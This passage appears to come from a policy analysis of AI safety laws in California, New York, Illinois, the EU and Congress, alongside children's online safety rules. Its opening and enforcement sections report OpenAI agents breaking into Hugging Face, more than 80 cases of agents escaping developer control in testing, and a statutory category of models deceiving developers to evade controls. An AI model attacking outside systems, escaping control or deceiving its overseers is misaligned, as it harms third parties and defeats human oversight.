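SB 53 also lets a company withdraw a commitment, as long as it does so publicly. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors stronger safety rules, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause took effect eight weeks after SB 53 did, in a policy separate from the framework it wrote for California. Even if the promise had been in that framework, Anthropic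 could have dropped it by giving reasons, and it gave reasons anyway.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply. The statute's definitions show why. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks the state made a mistake.

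OpenAI, which opposed the 2024 bill, now wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security. This requirement would fill the gap that OpenAI's own agents had exposed.

### Enforcement so far

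No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, he used older law, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing.

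The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000. But the New Mexico jury in the Meta case reached $375 million by counting the young people affected, and California's courts might also count people instead of incidents. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

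Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, the state was still seeking basic facts by subpoena more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, so verification was not working well.

Private groups can't sue under SB 53. Four advocacy organizations instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month under the unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face break-in until days after it happened.

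### New York, Illinois and the objections from both sides

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same thresholds as California's law and much of the same wording, and differs mostly in enforcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, including rules on what developers must disclose after an incident.

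Illinois went further in 2026. Most of its SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 large developers must hire independent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed the three states' shared approach as a route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would give the three states considerable national influence.

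Critics of regulation object that such laws are still too costly and too vague. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators narrow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, warned in December that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. He thinks inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most.

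The cost objection is weak against these laws. They exempt nearly every small company, and under SB 53 an ordinary system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A better objection is that punishing a company for breaking its own plan gives it a reason to write a vaguer one. This could easily happen under SB 53, which lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum for what the company must promise.

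Safety advocates think the industry is still writing the rules. ARI points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from declaring that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks, and that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

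The legislative history supports the advocates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine frontier AI frameworks and found that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. California and New York both considered requiring outside assessment but removed the requirement. But the Illinois law, which passed with OpenAI's backing, suggests that a modest statute can be a step toward a stricter one.

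Compulsory audits would have problems too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a similar law, told the same panel that his state is trying to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Schruers said legislators first have to decide what an audit would measure, a fair point that applies equally to the audits the companies promised in the September accord.

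Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, don't claim that statutes are enough. On September 4, 2026, they called on the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, saying AI was likely to advance faster than government could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

### The European code of practice

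The European Union's AI Act is a more demanding version of the same idea. It places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses one. The Commission can also designate smaller models. A code of practice, published in July 2025 after consultations that included the companies, sets out how to comply.

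Companies must meet their duties under the law whether or not they choose to sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, and those that refuse must show it some other way. Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail in their duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act |
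|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Bill in the House |
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup>; the Commission can add others | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Reports required |
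| Outside checks | Optional, but the company must disclose them | Optional, but the company must disclose them | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Audits required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million a day in the June draft |

The European rules cover a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the EU act, although future incidents may not be. The break-in fell under one disclosure law but not another because the two define an incident differently.

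### The FRONTIER Act and the elections

A bill in Congress would make much of this national. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power goes beyond anything in the state laws and would give officials an explicit legal basis for the kind of intervention they improvised with export controls in June.

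The main dispute is about preemption. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal version. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

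The bill as introduced would still have barred states from adding substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that replaced this with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. Her new version would also add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

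A federal floor answers Carson's objection but gives up most of what the industry wanted from a federal law. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, and a federal agency's as well. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections, so that the public would lose little under a uniform standard. CCIA has said it wants harmony and not preemption for its own sake, and its response to a strict national law would test that claim.

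Trahan's change came sixteen days after the November 3 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. From January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate. Wiener won a House seat on a platform that includes independently verified safety standards.

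The new majority can set the agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas to AI companies, but it can't pass a law alone. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Lawmakers still disagree about preemption, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). At the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

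The states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and full control of six more state governments. In California, Wiener predicted in February that mandatory audits could return under Newsom's successor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

### Laws for chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies the same method to companion chatbots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law also sets a few requirements directly. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must say that it is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images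 for that user.

SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that SB 53 does not give families. But its duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, a condition that also weakened the federal children's privacy act. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The law may have contributed, though the company was also facing several lawsuits by then.

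California has since passed two stricter laws, SB 1119 on children's safety with companion chatbots and SB 867 on toys that contain chatbots. Neither was in force when the California Attorney General's Office mentioned them in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* in October 2026, so nobody can yet judge their effects. Binding rules for social media have a longer record.

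### Britain's design code

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code is the best example in support of binding rules. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, wrote its 15 standards under a 2018 law and gave companies until September 2, 2021 to comply. The code requires online services that people under 18 are likely to use to set privacy high and turn location tracking off by default, and it bars design tricks that push children to give up data. It leaves companies to work out how to meet most of the standards.

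Companies made several large changes in the months before the deadline. TikTok made accounts of users under 16 private by default in January 2021. In July Instagram did the same for new users under 16. In August YouTube made uploads by 13- to 17-year-olds private by default and turned off autoplay for them. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would stop targeting ads at under-18s based on their age, gender or interests. The companies made many of these changes outside Britain too.

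In a 2024 study published by a research center at the London School of Economics, Steve Wood counted the changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. He found 128, including 42 in 2021. The other years averaged about 12, counting the incomplete final year.

This is good evidence that the code sped up design changes, but it has weaknesses. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the office that wrote the code, so he was partly assessing his former employer's work. Frances Haugen's leak and hearings in Congress also came in 2021, although TikTok, Instagram and YouTube made their changes before her documents appeared. An announcement shows only that a company added a feature. When Arturo Béjar and his colleagues tested Instagram's safety tools for teenagers in 2025, most were ineffective or gone, but a count like Wood's would have included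 such tools when they appeared.

### Australia's ban and the cost of checking ages

Australia regulated access to social media instead of its design. Since December 10, 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

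In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first days, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so many children evidently had several accounts. No voluntary age limit had removed or restricted nearly as many accounts. But the figure came from the platforms' reports to the regulator and counts accounts, not children who stopped using social media. It also doesn't measure whether children are happier or safer. A child can open a new account with a false age, borrow a parent's or watch videos without logging in. The regulator acknowledged from the start that some under-16s would keep their accounts.

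When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and some other harmful material on July 25, 2025, people quickly looked for ways around them. Proton, which sells software that can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that its British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 percent. Some users got past a face scan on Discord, a chat service, by showing it a video game character. Many of those who evaded the checks were presumably adults who didn't want to identify themselves.

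Their reluctance was reasonable. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor. Discord had collected the photos to settle disputes about users' ages. Australia's law bars platforms from making a government document the only way to prove age, but the alternatives, such as estimating age from a face, are least reliable for users close to 16. Schruers noted that some American laws require age checks while restricting the data companies could use for them.

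### American courts and free speech

California copied Britain's code in a 2022 law, which fared much worse because the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as their users'. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that one central duty was probably unconstitutional. That duty would have required companies to report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. The court held that this compelled them to express opinions and enlisted them as censors. The judge blocked the whole act again in March 2025, so none of it was in force two and a half years after Newsom signed it.

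Federal judges also struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025 that required parental consent before minors could open social media accounts. Other rulings that year favored the states. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. In August it let Mississippi enforce a law on social media accounts while a challenge continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September an appeals court allowed most of California's law against addictive feeds to stand.

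These decisions also bear on AI safety plans. In September 2024 the appeals court that covers California held that the state probably could not make X, Elon Musk's social network, report how it defined hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject, catastrophic risk. The Trump administration attacked this sort of disclosure in its December 2025 order on state AI laws.

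The First Amendment argument looks weaker for AI than for social media. A framework describes how a company tests its own product, much as a drug label describes side effects, whereas the laws the court blocked concerned what other people may say online. SB 53 also lets the company decide the conclusions in its framework. But a law that specified which risks developers must take seriously would be easier to challenge, so the First Amendment gives legislators a reason to let companies write their own frameworks.

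### Which comparisons are fair

Teenagers' privacy offers the fairest comparison between promises and rules, because both covered the same feature and anyone could check it. Two years after companies signed Europe's voluntary principles in 2009, most of the sites tested still didn't make minors' profiles private by default. In the year before Britain's binding deadline, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all adopted some version of private defaults. Public opinion had turned against the platforms in the twelve years between the principles and the deadline, so the law doesn't explain all of the change, but the size of the difference and the timing suggest that it contributed.

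Safety frameworks allow a similar but less conclusive comparison. By June 2026 Mistral still hadn't published the framework it had promised at Seoul. It has signed the EU code, which obliges companies with systemic-risk models to write a framework and send it to the Commission. If Mistral does so now that the Commission can fine it, binding rules will have achieved something a promise did not. The public might still not see the document, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risk.

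Platforms closed 4.7 million accounts under Australia's ban, which shows that they can find far more young users when they risk a fine than they did under voluntary age limits. The closures do not show that the ban protects children, and the research on average harm gives reason to expect a modest benefit at most.

Comparing SB 53 with the 2023 commitments is also premature, since the law has been in force for less than a year and most of the companies it covers had already promised to do much of what it requires. The record of rules protecting young users may make such a law look more promising than it is. Anyone who opens an account can see its privacy settings, but only the developer and the people it gives access to can see the safeguards on an unreleased model. Outsiders could therefore notice breaches of the British code, while SB 53 has to rely on developers' staff and the state's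 own investigators to find them.

Researchers could test the chemical industry's voluntary program because federal law required factories to report their emissions publicly and by name, whether or not their owners had joined. Under SB 53, California collects some comparable information about AI developers. In January it will start publishing yearly reports on safety incidents, but these will be anonymous and combined, so nobody outside the government will be able to compare companies.
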